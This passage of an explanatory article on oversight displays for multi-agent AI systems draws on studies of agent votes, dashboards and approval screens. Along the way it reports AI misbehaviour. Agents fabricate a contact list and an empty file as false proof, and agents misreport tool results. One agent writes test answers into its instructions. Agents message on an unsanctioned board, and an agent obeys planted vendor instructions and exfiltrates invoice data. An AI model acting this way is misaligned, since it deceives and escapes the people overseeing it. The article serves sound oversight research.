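The average of *m* independent estimates would have a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent estimates that the group is worth:

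*m* = *n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

Five agents with a correlation of 0.6 are worth 5/3.4, or about 1.5 independent agents. Twenty are worth about 1.6, and adding more cannot raise this above 1/0.6, or about 1.7. Two agents with a correlation of 0.1 are worth about 1.8, so replacing many similar agents with two that work differently could improve the estimate.

The formula assumes that the agents are equally accurate, that their errors average out to zero over many tasks, and that the system takes a simple average. If every agent undercounts patients because it overlooks telephone bookings, adding agents won't help, and even 1.5 is too high. The correlation must also be between the agents' errors, not their answers, since two agents that are always right will always agree.

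The formula is only a rough guide to votes, but an invented example shows the same problem. Five agents answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right 80% of the time. On 60% of the questions they all share one answer, right or wrong. On the rest they answer independently, so the correlation between their errors is 0.6.

| Situation | Chance that the answer is wrong |
|---|---|
| One agent answers | 20% |
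| Five correlated agents all agree | 16% |
| Five independent agents all agree | 0.1% |

When the agents are correlated, agreement among all five is only slightly stronger evidence than one agent's judgment. Suppose the same rates apply when all five judge an action harmless. Under the earlier 9.1% threshold, the reviewer should approve the action if the agents are independent and hold it if they are correlated, but the summary "all five agents approve" would be true in both cases.

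The 0.6 is only an illustration. An organization can estimate its own figure by running its agents separately on past tasks with known answers and checking how often they are wrong together. Using different models or giving agents different evidence may lower the correlation, but this is worth measuring.

Reviewers are unlikely to make this correction themselves. Amin and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Enke and Zimmermann in which people neglected the correlation between their sources, and a 2010 study in which people made the same mistake in financial decisions. They also cite research in which AI predictions sometimes made radiologists' diagnoses worse because the doctors combined them badly with what they already knew. These studies didn't test tallies of agents' votes, but there's little reason to expect people to do better with those.

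### What to report

A summary that reports agreement or disagreement should draw on four records. This is a proposal based on the failures above.

| Record | What it can reveal | How to get it |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent's answer before discussion | Dissent that later disappeared | The orchestrator saves the answers before sharing any |
| Changes of position, with stated reasons | Whether an argument or only the majority moved an agent | Software finds the changes, and the agent gives its reason |
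| The evidence each agent saw | Agents that share one source, or one agent with unique evidence | The log of files opened and messages received |
| The rule that produced the final answer | Agreement that the system was built to produce | The system's settings |

Summaries need to give the reasons for changes of position because many of these changes are improvements. In Zhu and colleagues' audit, one agent first concluded that placing breathing tubes in patients aboard a helicopter was no less effective than doing so elsewhere. It changed to the right answer after noting that 30 attempts were too few to dismiss two tubes that had gone into the esophagus. When asked whether cancer surgery has worse results in July, three agents gave three different answers. In the next round, they all moved to the same wrong answer while citing the same findings as before.

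A model's stated reason may not be its real one, so software should also record whether the agent received new evidence between its two answers. A lack of new evidence doesn't prove that the agent merely conformed, since the helicopter agent had no new evidence but did have a better argument.

The rule for settling disagreement matters because some systems keep going until their agents agree or reach a limit on rounds. In such a system, "the agents reached a consensus" may only mean that the system stopped as designed. Other systems take a majority vote, weight votes by stated confidence, or let one agent decide.

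Suppose the clinics' agents had discussed the deletion, and the backup agent had given in. The orchestrator could then have truthfully written "All three agents recommend deletion." With the four records, it could write this instead:

> All three agents now recommend deletion, but the backup agent first recommended waiting. It switched after reading the others' answers, without opening any new files. It was the only agent that had read the storage log, which lists the backup as empty. The agents all run on the same model, and the system stops when they agree.

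That takes 51 words, and a full table of each agent's view in each round would take far more, so most of the four records belong in the drill-down. The storage log is the most important part of the request, and the last sentence could be cut first if space were short.

None of these experiments tested such a format on human reviewers. Zhu and colleagues recommend showing clinicians much of the same information, including the vote, the dissenters' reasons and changes between rounds, but they didn't measure whether doing so improves decisions.

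The format also assumes that one organization controls all the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from arrangements in which several organizations run agents under shared rules and none controls the whole system. In those arrangements, an organization may be unable to get the first answers or logs of another organization's agents, and its summary should list them as missing evidence.

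### When a summary can leave dissent out

A summary can omit an objection that wouldn't change the decision even if the reviewer took it seriously, such as the style checker's objection in the earlier three-checker example. It can also omit an objection that somebody has checked against the original evidence and found to be wrong. For example, if the backup agent objects because of the storage log, and a technician then opens the file and restores the data, the request only has to report the successful restore.

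An agent being outvoted or lacking a relevant title is not enough reason to leave its objection out of the summary. If the agent withdrew the objection, that is a good reason to omit it only if new evidence or a sound argument answered it.

Some dissent is noise. Lee and colleagues' models changed about 7% of their decisions when they reread the same company filing. If five copies of a model each had an independent 7% chance of departing from their usual answer, at least one would do so about 30% of the time. When a lone dissenter has seen the same evidence as the others and gives no specific reason, the system can ask it again several times. If the objection doesn't recur, the system can leave it out of the summary and keep it in the drill-down. An objection that points to a particular file or finding is worth checking against that file, even if the agent doesn't repeat it.

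## Showing the state of a multi-agent system

A reviewer can check an agent's objection once the agents have given their answers. But someone overseeing agents that are still working has to decide whether to let them continue, often before anyone has objected. To decide, she needs to know the state of the system, meaning every current fact about it that could affect whether she should let them continue.

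| Part of the state | What the reviewer needs to know | Where the record usually is |
|---|---|---|
| Goals and progress | Which conditions the job must meet, and which hold now | The original request, and checks on the results |
| Activity | What each agent is doing, and since when | Each agent's own trace |
| Messages and handoffs | What one agent passed to another, and how the receiver interpreted it | Partly with the sender, partly with the receiver |
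| Shared files | What each file contains, and who last changed it | The file system |
| Permissions | What each agent could do next | The access-control system |
| Open conflicts | Which records, plans or agents contradict each other | Nowhere, until someone compares them |
| Gaps in observation | Which agents and channels nobody is recording | Nowhere, unless someone keeps a list |

Reid and colleagues warn that no single record shows everything that happened. One of their examples illustrates this, although they use it to argue for structured forms. A contractor asks a company chatbot to arrange a trip to Sydney. The chatbot sends an accurate request to a booking agent but leaves out where the contractor is flying from. The booking agent assumes the traveler is an executive from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. The chatbot's log contains an accurate message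 and the booking agent's log contains a successful purchase, so someone has to compare the two to notice that the chatbot never supplied a departure airport. If the request had been a form, the empty airport field would have prompted the booking agent to ask, and a display could have shown that the field was empty.

The orchestrator's log is the most complete record, but it has gaps too. Reid and colleagues point out that if someone shuts an orchestrator down, the agents it launched may keep running unseen. A complete system can also be a component of a larger one, as in the software for building agent systems described in *MyAG* (Zhang, 2026). The inner system has its own execution record and, in one mode, keeps its memory between calls. Neither appears in an outer log that lists only calls and replies.

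MyAG distinguishes which components exist and can reach each other, what the workflow allows, and what actually ran. Many displays merge these. Zhang separated them to make components easier to reuse, but the separation would also help a reviewer, who can spot a step that ran outside the plan only if the display shows both the plan and the record of what ran. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, a mistake that a display encourages when it shows only the plan.

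### The valve light at Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to release pressure, as it should have, and then stuck open. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. The operators thought the valve had closed because of a light in the control room, but according to the President's Commission that investigated the accident, the light showed only that a signal to close the valve had been sent. The plant had added the light to show the valve's position after the valve stuck open a year earlier.

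The operators also cut the flow of emergency cooling water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, because a water-level reading made them think the system was filling up. Much of the reactor core was no longer covered by water and was severely damaged.

The light at Three Mile Island accurately showed the signal but not its effect, and a software reply can have the same limitation. If an agent asks a server to delete a file, a reply of "OK" may mean only that the server accepted the request. A display that reports this as "File deleted" repeats the designers' mistake. To report the effect, the system has to check afterwards whether the file is gone.

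### Recorded events and self-reports

Many agent displays have even weaker evidence than a record of the command, because they repeat what the agent wrote about its own work. Mitchell and colleagues describe agents that invent tools, call real ones with the wrong settings or misreport what a tool returned. A reviewer therefore needs to know what kind of evidence each line on the screen rests on. These three lines about the clinics' backup sound alike:

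| Line on the screen | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|
| "The backup is complete." | The backup agent's own report |
| "The backup program finished without an error." | A recorded event |
| "50 records restored from the backup at 9:40." | A test of the effect |

A recorded event is a log entry that ordinary software makes when something happens, such as a login or a change to a file. It is usually better evidence than a self-report if the agents can't edit the log. But an example from Reid and colleagues shows that it still needs careful reading.

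In mid-2025, four agents in the AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents share a digital workspace, were organizing an event. One of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file named as if it were an exported mailing list. Every agent that came across the file took it as proof that the list existed. The four agents spent four days searching for the contacts, even though people repeatedly told them there weren't any.

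The file really had been created, so a display showing only its name would have supported the false belief. A label such as "Empty file, created by Claude Sonnet, no source" would have shown that the belief was false. Reid and colleagues recommend attaching this kind of information about origin to shared files.

The display should still include agents' self-reports, since an agent's stated reason for a step may not appear anywhere else. It should label them, for example as "agent's own account", and show them beside the recorded events so that mismatches are easy to see.

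### Averages, collapsed steps and old data

If three agents have finished and a fourth has done 20% of its work, the average progress is 80%. That figure is useless to a reviewer if the fourth agent is testing the backup. Showing the worst status among the agents avoids this, but in a large system it produces too many warnings. If each of 20 agents has an independent 5% chance of showing a minor warning at any moment, the overall status will be a warning 64% of the time, and people will learn to ignore it. It is better to base the overall status on the conditions the job requires and show minor warnings one level down.

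Collapsing steps into one line can also hide a failure. "Legal holds: done" might cover one successful search, one rejected login and one successfully written report. The line should show anything that failed or didn't run, as "Legal holds: 1 of 2 registers searched" does. Even then, some errors are visible only in the details. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch a wrong value in a low-level command. For example, an agent may choose the right deletion tool but give it the wrong cut-off date.

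Old data can look the same as current data. At Three Mile Island, the printer that listed alarms fell more than two hours behind events and at one point jammed. An agent display has the same fault if it still shows "Running" for an agent that crashed an hour ago because no newer message has arrived. The display should show when each status was last updated, and replace the status with "Unknown since 10:07" when updates stop.

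A regular signal from the agent's software shows only that the program is running. An agent can send signals all day while repeating the same failed search, so the display should also show when the work last changed. A display that reads an agent's permissions only at the start of a job will be wrong if someone withdraws access halfway through.

This does not mean that every reading should be on the screen. Early in the Three Mile Island accident, more than 100 alarms went off, and operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Some of the key indicators were on the back of the control panel.

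### Channels that nobody watches

A display can be accurate and up to date about everything it covers and still miss important activity. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board in July 2026.

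It is therefore risky for a summary to say "No messages between agents." It is safer to say "No messages in the official log" and to list beside it the places where agents could leave information for each other without any record. The AI Village's false belief spread through a shared folder, which a log of messages alone would not have shown.

Software can draft the list by taking every component that an agent can reach and removing those that have working logs. It can't list routes that nobody knows about, but it can look for effects without a recorded cause, such as an agent opening a file that no instruction, search or message in its log mentions. The agent may have learned about the file through an unlogged route, but models also sometimes guess file names correctly, so this check will produce false alarms. Blocking connections that agents don't need is more dependable and also shortens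 the list.

### Situation awareness

Designers of cockpits and control rooms have worked on these problems for decades. One of their main ideas is situation awareness, which came out of research on fighter pilots, according to *The influence of user interface design on task performance and situation awareness*. Mica Endsley's widely used model divides it into three levels. Here is how they would apply to an agent that deletes records:

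1. *Perception* is noticing the relevant facts. The deletion agent loaded its list at 10:05, and the records agent corrected the list at 10:31.
2. *Comprehension* is understanding what the facts mean together. The deletion agent has the old list, which includes people who are still patients.
3. *Projection* is anticipating what comes next. If someone approves the job now, those patients' records will go.

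Most agent dashboards support only perception, leaving the reviewer to work out what the information means and what may happen next. Designers use goal-directed task analysis to find out what she needs at these higher levels. They start from her goals, identify the decisions each goal involves, and list what she must notice, understand and anticipate for each decision. This complements the search for facts that could change a decision, because it also covers what she must keep track of between decisions.

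Researchers use the same analysis to write questions for the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). They freeze a simulation at random moments, ask people what is going on, and compare their answers with the truth. In an alternative, the Situation Present Assessment Method, they ask questions while the work continues. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* notes that SAGAT detects differences between conditions better when researchers ask the questions at random times than when they ask them all at the end.

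*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 systematic reviews covering at least 477 studies and found 38 tools for measuring situation awareness. Most had little evidence behind them. SAGAT had the most evidence of validity, but the reviews also raised concerns about how practical it is. Researchers had used most of the tools with healthcare workers, mostly in simulations.

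This is evidence that researchers can measure awareness, but it doesn't show that improving awareness through a display will improve decisions. The article on remotely controlled cars cautions that awareness and performance might be different. Some critics go further, and one whom Moens and colleagues quote calls situation awareness "just a label for a variety of cognitive processing activities".

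The three levels are a useful checklist for agent systems, whether or not the theory holds up. Software is also easier to freeze for a test than a hospital ward. But projection is harder, because an agent may change its plan or launch another agent, whereas a pilot can use physics to predict where the aircraft will be in a minute.

### Ecological interface design

Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed ecological interface design around 1990, mainly for industrial plants. While situation awareness researchers study what an operator needs to know, ecological designers analyze the work itself to find the constraints that must hold for the plant to function, whatever anyone is doing. The display shows these constraints so that an operator can see when the plant violates one.

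If 10 liters a minute flow into a tank and 7 flow out, but the water level stays the same, 3 liters a minute are going somewhere else. An operator who sees the inflow, outflow and level displayed as a balance can spot the leak even if the designers never thought of that fault and set no alarm for it.

The method describes a system at several levels, usually five. Moving up a level explains why something is there, and moving down explains how it works.

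| Level | In a power plant | In the clinics' deletion job |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Generate electricity safely | Remove records that the clinics no longer need and are allowed to delete |
| Balances and rules | Water in equals water out plus the change in storage | Records found equal records to delete plus records to keep; every deleted record has a copy that someone can restore |
| General functions | Cooling | Selecting, checking, backing up and deleting |
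| Components | Pumps and valves | Agents, databases and permissions |
| Physical details | Where a valve is and whether it is open | File names, server addresses and individual commands |

Much of the experimental evidence comes from small simulated plants. It generally suggests that ecological displays help people diagnose unfamiliar faults, with less benefit in routine operation. This is encouraging for oversight, because unfamiliar faults are the ones that need a person, but there appears to be no comparable test with software agents.

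The second row of the table is probably the most useful part to borrow. Records, payments and files have to add up, and ordinary software can check the sums without relying on anything an agent wrote. The approach is less useful for a research report or an advertising campaign, where few quantities must balance. A designer can still show weaker rules there, such as a requirement that every factual claim have a source.

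### OrchVis

*OrchVis* (Zhou, 2025) describes a display organized by goals. A goal is a condition that should hold, such as having a confirmed ticket from Atlanta to San Francisco for under $400. A task is a way of achieving a goal, such as searching for flights and applying a coupon.

The user describes a job in ordinary language, and the orchestrator turns it into a hierarchy of goals. For a trip, the screen initially shows only flight, hotel and itinerary. The user can open and correct each one before starting the agents. While the agents work, a program called the verifier compares the results with conditions that software can check, and the screen shows progress for each goal.

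If an outbound flight clashes with an evening show, the screen flags both goals. The user can then open a planning panel that shows the goals in an upper layer and the agents' tasks and tool calls in a lower one. A text panel suggests repairs, and the user can compare their predicted progress, risk and cost. The system pauses only the affected work.

This drill-down is sensible because the reviewer starts from a problem instead of guessing which agent's log to open. It also covers open conflicts, which no agent's trace contains.

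The score that OrchVis calculates for each goal needs more care. With *h* of *H* essential conditions met and *s* of *K* optional ones, it is

*S* = *h*/*H* + λ(*s*/*K*)

where λ is the weight on the optional conditions. Suppose λ is 0.5. A plan that meets three of four essential conditions and every optional one scores 1.25. A plan that meets all the essential conditions and no optional ones scores 1.00, so the plan that fails looks better. OrchVis also reports separately whether the goal has been achieved, and a reviewer should see that first.

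A bigger concern is the principle that the display should hide an agent's steps once it has achieved the goal. In the fruit-fly laboratory, a check on the output alone would have marked the goal as achieved and hidden the fact that the agent used only one fly. Goals should therefore include conditions on how the work is done, such as "uses every fly".

Zhou reports no user study or benchmark test and leaves both to future work. OrchVis offers design ideas, but there is no evidence yet that it helps anyone supervise agents.

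### AgentGUI

*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) instead organizes its display around the agents. Its dashboard is a pixel-art office where each agent has a desk, and agents on the same job can form a team that shares files. The user can open a desk to see the agent's activity, task definition, files and technical messages. The user can read the agent's trace as a feed of reasoning and tool calls, a timeline of how the agent spent its time, a technical log or a stream of terminal commands. Smaller figures beside a desk represent agents that the main agent has launched, and the user can open their traces too.

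In a study, eight people each answered questions about two finished traces, one in AgentGUI and one in an existing dashboard. Each trace had 14 or 15 questions, such as what files the agent had produced or how long a step took.

| | Existing dashboard | AgentGUI |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per question | 145 seconds | 90 seconds |
| Correct answers | 80% | 93% |

Both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.023 for time and p = 0.031 for accuracy). One score of 50% pulled down the existing dashboard's average accuracy, which would be about 84% without it. The largest time saving was 74 seconds, on questions about output files. On questions about how the agent spent its time, people saved 59 seconds (p = 0.008). That is the lowest p-value the test can give with eight people, and it means all eight were faster.

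Both displays contained the same kinds of information, so the result supports the way AgentGUI arranges it. But the quiz told people where to look, and they knew what they were looking for, while a reviewer usually knows neither. In one trace, an agent assigned to improve a set of instructions had written the answers to the practice questions into them, which its task forbade. It scored 100% on the practice questions and 42% on the real test. Noticing that without being told to look for it is closer to what oversight requires than finding a file quickly. The study also used traces of single agents that had already finished, and Zhao and colleagues leave live supervision of several agents to future work.

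AgentGUI also has an automated manager, a model that splits the task into criteria, looks for evidence in the trace and files, and sends the agent back to work if something is missing. In a test, small models had to produce 15 files from an invented patient's chart. After one audit by the manager, the average completion rate rose from 44% to 78% for one model and from 92% to 98% for the largest. The scoring program checked whether the files were present, the same evidence that misled the agents in the AI Village. A reviewer would also need to know whether the files' contents were right.

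A goal view is better for deciding whether to intervene, and an agent view is better for finding out what went wrong. Neither paper describes a field for activity that the system doesn't record.

### A screen for four agents

Suppose the clinics hold their deletion and try again with better checks. The job now has four agents: the records, policy and backup agents from before, and a deletion agent that will remove the records after approval. The orchestrator assigns the work, but ordinary software builds the screen from logs that the agents can't edit. At 10:42, the top line reads:

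> Not safe to delete: 0 of 3 conditions met. The deletion agent has an old list and permission to use it.

Below that are the fields. The invented values show how each might look.

| Field | On the screen at 10:42 | Source | If the data are missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition 1: no treatment in seven years | 41,200 records found = 39,344 to delete + 1,850 to keep + 6 not checked | Counts from the patient database | A question mark in place of the missing number |
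| Condition 2: no legal hold | North: searched, none found. South: login rejected at 9:52 | The registers' access logs | "No record of a search" |
| Condition 3: a backup that works | Restore test running since 10:35 | The restore program | "Never tested" |
| Permanent effects so far | 0 records deleted | A count in the database, taken at 10:42 | "Unknown: records may have gone" |
| Activity | Records agent finished; policy agent waiting for a login; backup agent testing; deletion agent silent since 10:07 | Events recorded outside the agents | "Unknown since" and the time of the last event |
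| Handoffs | The deletion agent loaded 41,200 records at 10:05. The current list has 39,344 | The sender's and receiver's logs, compared by software | "Sent, but no record of receipt" |
| Shared files | Deletion list, version 2, from the records agent at 10:31 | The file system | "Creator unknown" |
| Permissions | The deletion agent can delete any patient record until noon | The access-control system, read at 10:42 | "Could not read: assume access is still on" |
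| Open conflicts | The backup dashboard lists a full copy, but the storage log lists an empty file | A rule that compares the two | "Comparison did not run" |
| Agents' own accounts | Deletion agent: "Ready to delete using the current list" | The agent's last message | "No report" |
| Not observed | Activity inside the database supplier's support agent | The list of components, minus those with working logs | "List not reviewed since" and the date |

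The handoff line would be hard to get from any one trace. The records agent correctly produced a new list, and the deletion agent correctly loaded the list it found at 10:05. The mismatch appears only when software compares the two traces, and it contradicts the deletion agent's own account.

The manager should withdraw the deletion agent's permission before investigating anything else, because the old list includes 1,850 people whose records the clinics must keep. Withdrawing it is quick and easy to reverse. She can then ask for a new login to the southern register and wait for the restore test.

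Eleven fields are too many to watch all morning. The top line and the three conditions can stay visible, while the other fields stay closed until something in them fails, conflicts or goes missing. Selecting any field should show the events behind it. For example, selecting the handoff line should show the two lists and when the agents saved and loaded them.

The last column matters most when the monitoring breaks. If the count of deleted records stops arriving, a blank space or a leftover zero would suggest that nothing has been deleted. The top line of the screen should show that the count is missing, because the manager can no longer tell whether the deletion has begun.

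## Laying out approval requests and reviews of finished work

The clinics' manager was watching her agents while they worked, which few people do. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers who used coding agents at work, most of them daily. The developers set limits for their agents and planned tasks with them, but rarely watched them run. They did most of their checking afterwards, so oversight depends largely on the screen that presents the finished work. For steps that can't be undone, it depends on the approval request that comes before them.

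### How developers review an agent's work

The interviews revealed four shortcuts:

- Developers read the agent's plan and assume that the agent followed it.
- They treat passing tests as proof that the code is right.
- They skim outputs, explanations and lists of changes for anything odd.
- They trust the agent when they don't know the subject. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, because the lines "looked legit".

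Another developer gave two agents the same prompt and felt safer when they agreed, but agreement is less reassuring the more likely the agents are to make the same mistakes.

These habits have good reasons behind them, since agents produce a great deal of code and people find it harder to read than their own. One developer spent "quite a bit of time" finding where to change a font size. Some people do read every line, particularly when colleagues will rely on the code. But anyone who reads only the plan will miss a step that the agent carried out badly, and tests catch only the faults that somebody thought to test for.

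Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at the same company as the researchers, and they mostly gave their agents small tasks, which may be why watching the agents seemed unnecessary. The interviews also date from mid-2025. Still, a designer should probably assume that the reader will skim.

### Three layouts for a finished answer

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check an agent's answers. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. The agent was Magentic-UI, which operates a web browser and records its steps as text and screenshots.

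In the first study, people used the ordinary trace while running several tasks at once. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common cause, in six attempts, was that the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Only three people noticed. In a restaurant order, the agent added two items but the log listed three, and the participant believed the log.

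The second study tried three shorter layouts, which the researchers made by hand:

- The *flowchart* shows the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- The *citation* layout is a short written answer with its justification. Underlined phrases open the screenshots behind them.
- The *specification* mostly ignores the order of the steps. It has a checklist of requirements that a correct answer must meet, followed by the assumptions the agent made, such as that a family buying a museum membership won't bring guests.

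Each person judged three finished answers with each layout, two of them wrong. The full trace was always available.

| Layout | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The first column amounts to 9, 12 and 15 catches out of 23. Each layout had its own set of tasks, so the specification may have had easier ones. People using it also opened the original trace eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citation layout. The specification may have helped partly by prompting people to check the trace, which would also explain the extra time.

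### Why a reasonable process misleads

When people accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. For the aquarium, a reasonable process is to find the prices of passes and daily tickets, multiply the ticket price by four visits, and subtract. These steps look equally reasonable whether the agent read the youth price on the aquarium's website or guessed it.

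A reasonable-looking process proves little about whether the answer is right. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that 30% of an agent's answers are wrong, and that its process looks reasonable for 95% of the right answers and 85% of the wrong ones. Seeing a reasonable process then lowers the chance of an error from 30% to about 28%. Suppose instead that the reviewer can see where each price came from, and that every price comes from the official page for 90% of right answers but only 20% of wrong ones. Seeing that all the prices came from the official page lowers the chance of an error from 30% to about 9%.

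A listed assumption helps differently, by showing where the agent could have done something else. One participant complained that citations lead readers down the agent's path, so they can check that path but have no reason to think of another. In the first study, only two people noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, and residency affects the price. A line such as "Assumes you are not a Washington resident" would have let any resident object at once.

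In the second study, six people praised the listed assumptions and two used them to find errors. This is promising but limited evidence, since nobody compared a specification that listed assumptions with one that didn't. Participants also liked seeing what the agent had failed to find. One said that the other two layouts conveyed confidence when there wasn't really any.

### Faster and surer, but hardly more accurate

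For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the specification to the full trace. Clicking a requirement or assumption scrolled the trace to the relevant text and screenshot. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers in each set were wrong.

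The paper reports the differences as Hedges' *g*, which is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | *g* (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
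| Confidence when missing a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The gain in accuracy is two extra correct judgments out of 48. The gain in speed is larger, but its interval includes zero.

The most worrying effect is on confidence. With the ordinary trace, people who wrongly accepted an answer were less sure (3.6) than people who rightly accepted one (5.1). With the new interface, the two groups were about equally sure (4.8 and 4.7), so a reviewer could no longer use her doubts to decide which answers to check again.

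The green ticks may be partly to blame, as the paper suggests. The researchers based them on the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a tick. A safer rule is to reserve the tick for requirements that software or a person has checked, and label the rest "agent's claim". Nobody appears to have tested whether this would bring confidence back down.

People also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. They could use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves, which few people would take the trouble to do at work. This may have hidden some of the difference between the interfaces.

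### Opening the evidence

In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) found much the same pattern with a different design. They first reviewed 96 records of web agents and found that only about 3 of the 12 steps in an average record mattered for checking the answer. The rest were steps like loading home pages and failed attempts. Their tool picks out the pages that matter and opens them as the agent saw them, with the same search terms and filters.

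Fourteen people checked eight answers, half with this tool and half with ordinary source links. Both versions included the full list of steps. Correct checks took 130 seconds with the tool and 168 without it, and confidence was 6.05 out of 7 with the tool and 4.82 without it. Accuracy was 82% with the tool and 75% without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the agent's answer was wrong, people using the tool still failed to submit the right one about a third of the time.

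Fairly good evidence suggests that a better drill-down saves reviewers time, but there is little evidence yet that it helps them catch more errors. It saves time partly by keeping the agent's search filters. If an agent searched for student apartments in the wrong city, a plain link may open the site's default page, and the reviewer has to rebuild the search before she can see the mistake. People never needed to leave the screen in half of the correct checks with the tool, compared with 5% of those with source links.

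The tool found 86% of the pages that human annotators considered necessary. A reviewer can't tell from the selected pages whether one is missing, so the full trace should stay one click away. An empty selection can also be useful. When one agent was asked for a wheelchair-accessible bar near a museum, it answered from general knowledge without consulting a page. The message "0 pages support this answer" would make that obvious.

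### When a flowchart does help

The flowchart's poor result doesn't mean that diagrams are useless. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, had 20 people review finished jobs, sometimes with a graph of the steps. Clicking on a step showed what went into it and what came out. People judged the work correctly in 15 of 23 sessions with the graph and 7 of 23 without it. How much it helped depended on the error:

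| What had gone wrong | Caught without the graph | Caught with the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups of articles went to each other's destinations | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| The agent never filled in the third spreadsheet | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent read a list of old reviews but didn't use it to remove duplicates | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| The agent took a fictional place in a CV to be in Europe | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

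A missing branch or a crossed arrow is easy to see in a graph, but a made-up town or an estimated ticket price is harder to spot because the step that contains it looks normal.

Every job in the study contained an error, so someone who rejected everything would have got a perfect score. The graph may have made people more suspicious as well as better informed.

People who compared sources, for example by checking the original request against the output, were right in 17 of 23 sessions, while those who looked only at the output were right in 1 of 10. Careful people may be more likely both to compare and to succeed, but putting the request next to the result takes almost no effort and makes the comparison easier.

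### The harmless-looking attachment

Some actions need approval before they happen, and the information that matters to the decision may come from many steps earlier. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". The agent reads a vendor's note containing planted instructions and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

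The user has allowed the agent to send e-mail, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable, so an ordinary approval prompt would show nothing wrong.

To catch this, a system needs the file's artifact lineage, which is the record of which earlier files and data it was made from. Let *L*(*z*) be everything behind a file *z*, including *z* itself. If an agent makes a new file *z*′ after reading *z*₁, *z*₂ and so on up to *z*ₖ, the system records that

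*L*(*z*′) ⊇ *L*(*z*₁) ∪ *L*(*z*₂) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*z*ₖ)

The new file inherits the history of everything the agent read while making it, so renaming or copying a file can't hide where it came from. The rule is cautious, because it includes files the agent read but may not have used. It also can't settle the auditor's case alone, since a proper file of totals would have the raw rows in its history too. The system must also record the operation to distinguish adding up the rows from copying them.

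The paper's design, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, has a monitor that keeps these records without relying on the agent's account. For each proposed action, the monitor returns one of three verdicts:

- *Unknown*: the history needed to judge the action is incomplete.
- *Violation*: the history is complete, and the action would break the user's restriction.
- *Allowed*: the history is complete, and the action would not break it.

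A gap in the history therefore never counts as permission.

The approval screen follows four principles:

1. Repeat the user's restriction word for word.
2. Show the exact tool, file and recipient from the system's own record, and check again if any of them changes after the review.
3. State the combined effect in one place. Here, the screen explains that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would give it to the auditor.
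4. Link every claim to the events behind it, and show missing evidence as missing.

The third principle covers the comprehension and projection levels of situation awareness. The screen leaves out the verdict, so the reviewer has to compare the effect with the restriction herself.

### Eighty people and 960 decisions

To test the screen, the researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and divided them among four versions. Each person approved or denied 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The full log and the Ledger differed only in how they organized the same facts.

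| Version | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension questions right | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16 seconds |
| Prompt with exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23 seconds |
| Restriction and full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 39 seconds |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33 seconds |

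Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all. People made 10 fewer unsafe approvals out of 120 when the facts were also organized by consequence. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, the estimated effect was −7.9 percentage points (95% interval −19.7 to 3.8). The Ledger probably helps, but the data are also compatible with no effect or a slightly harmful one.

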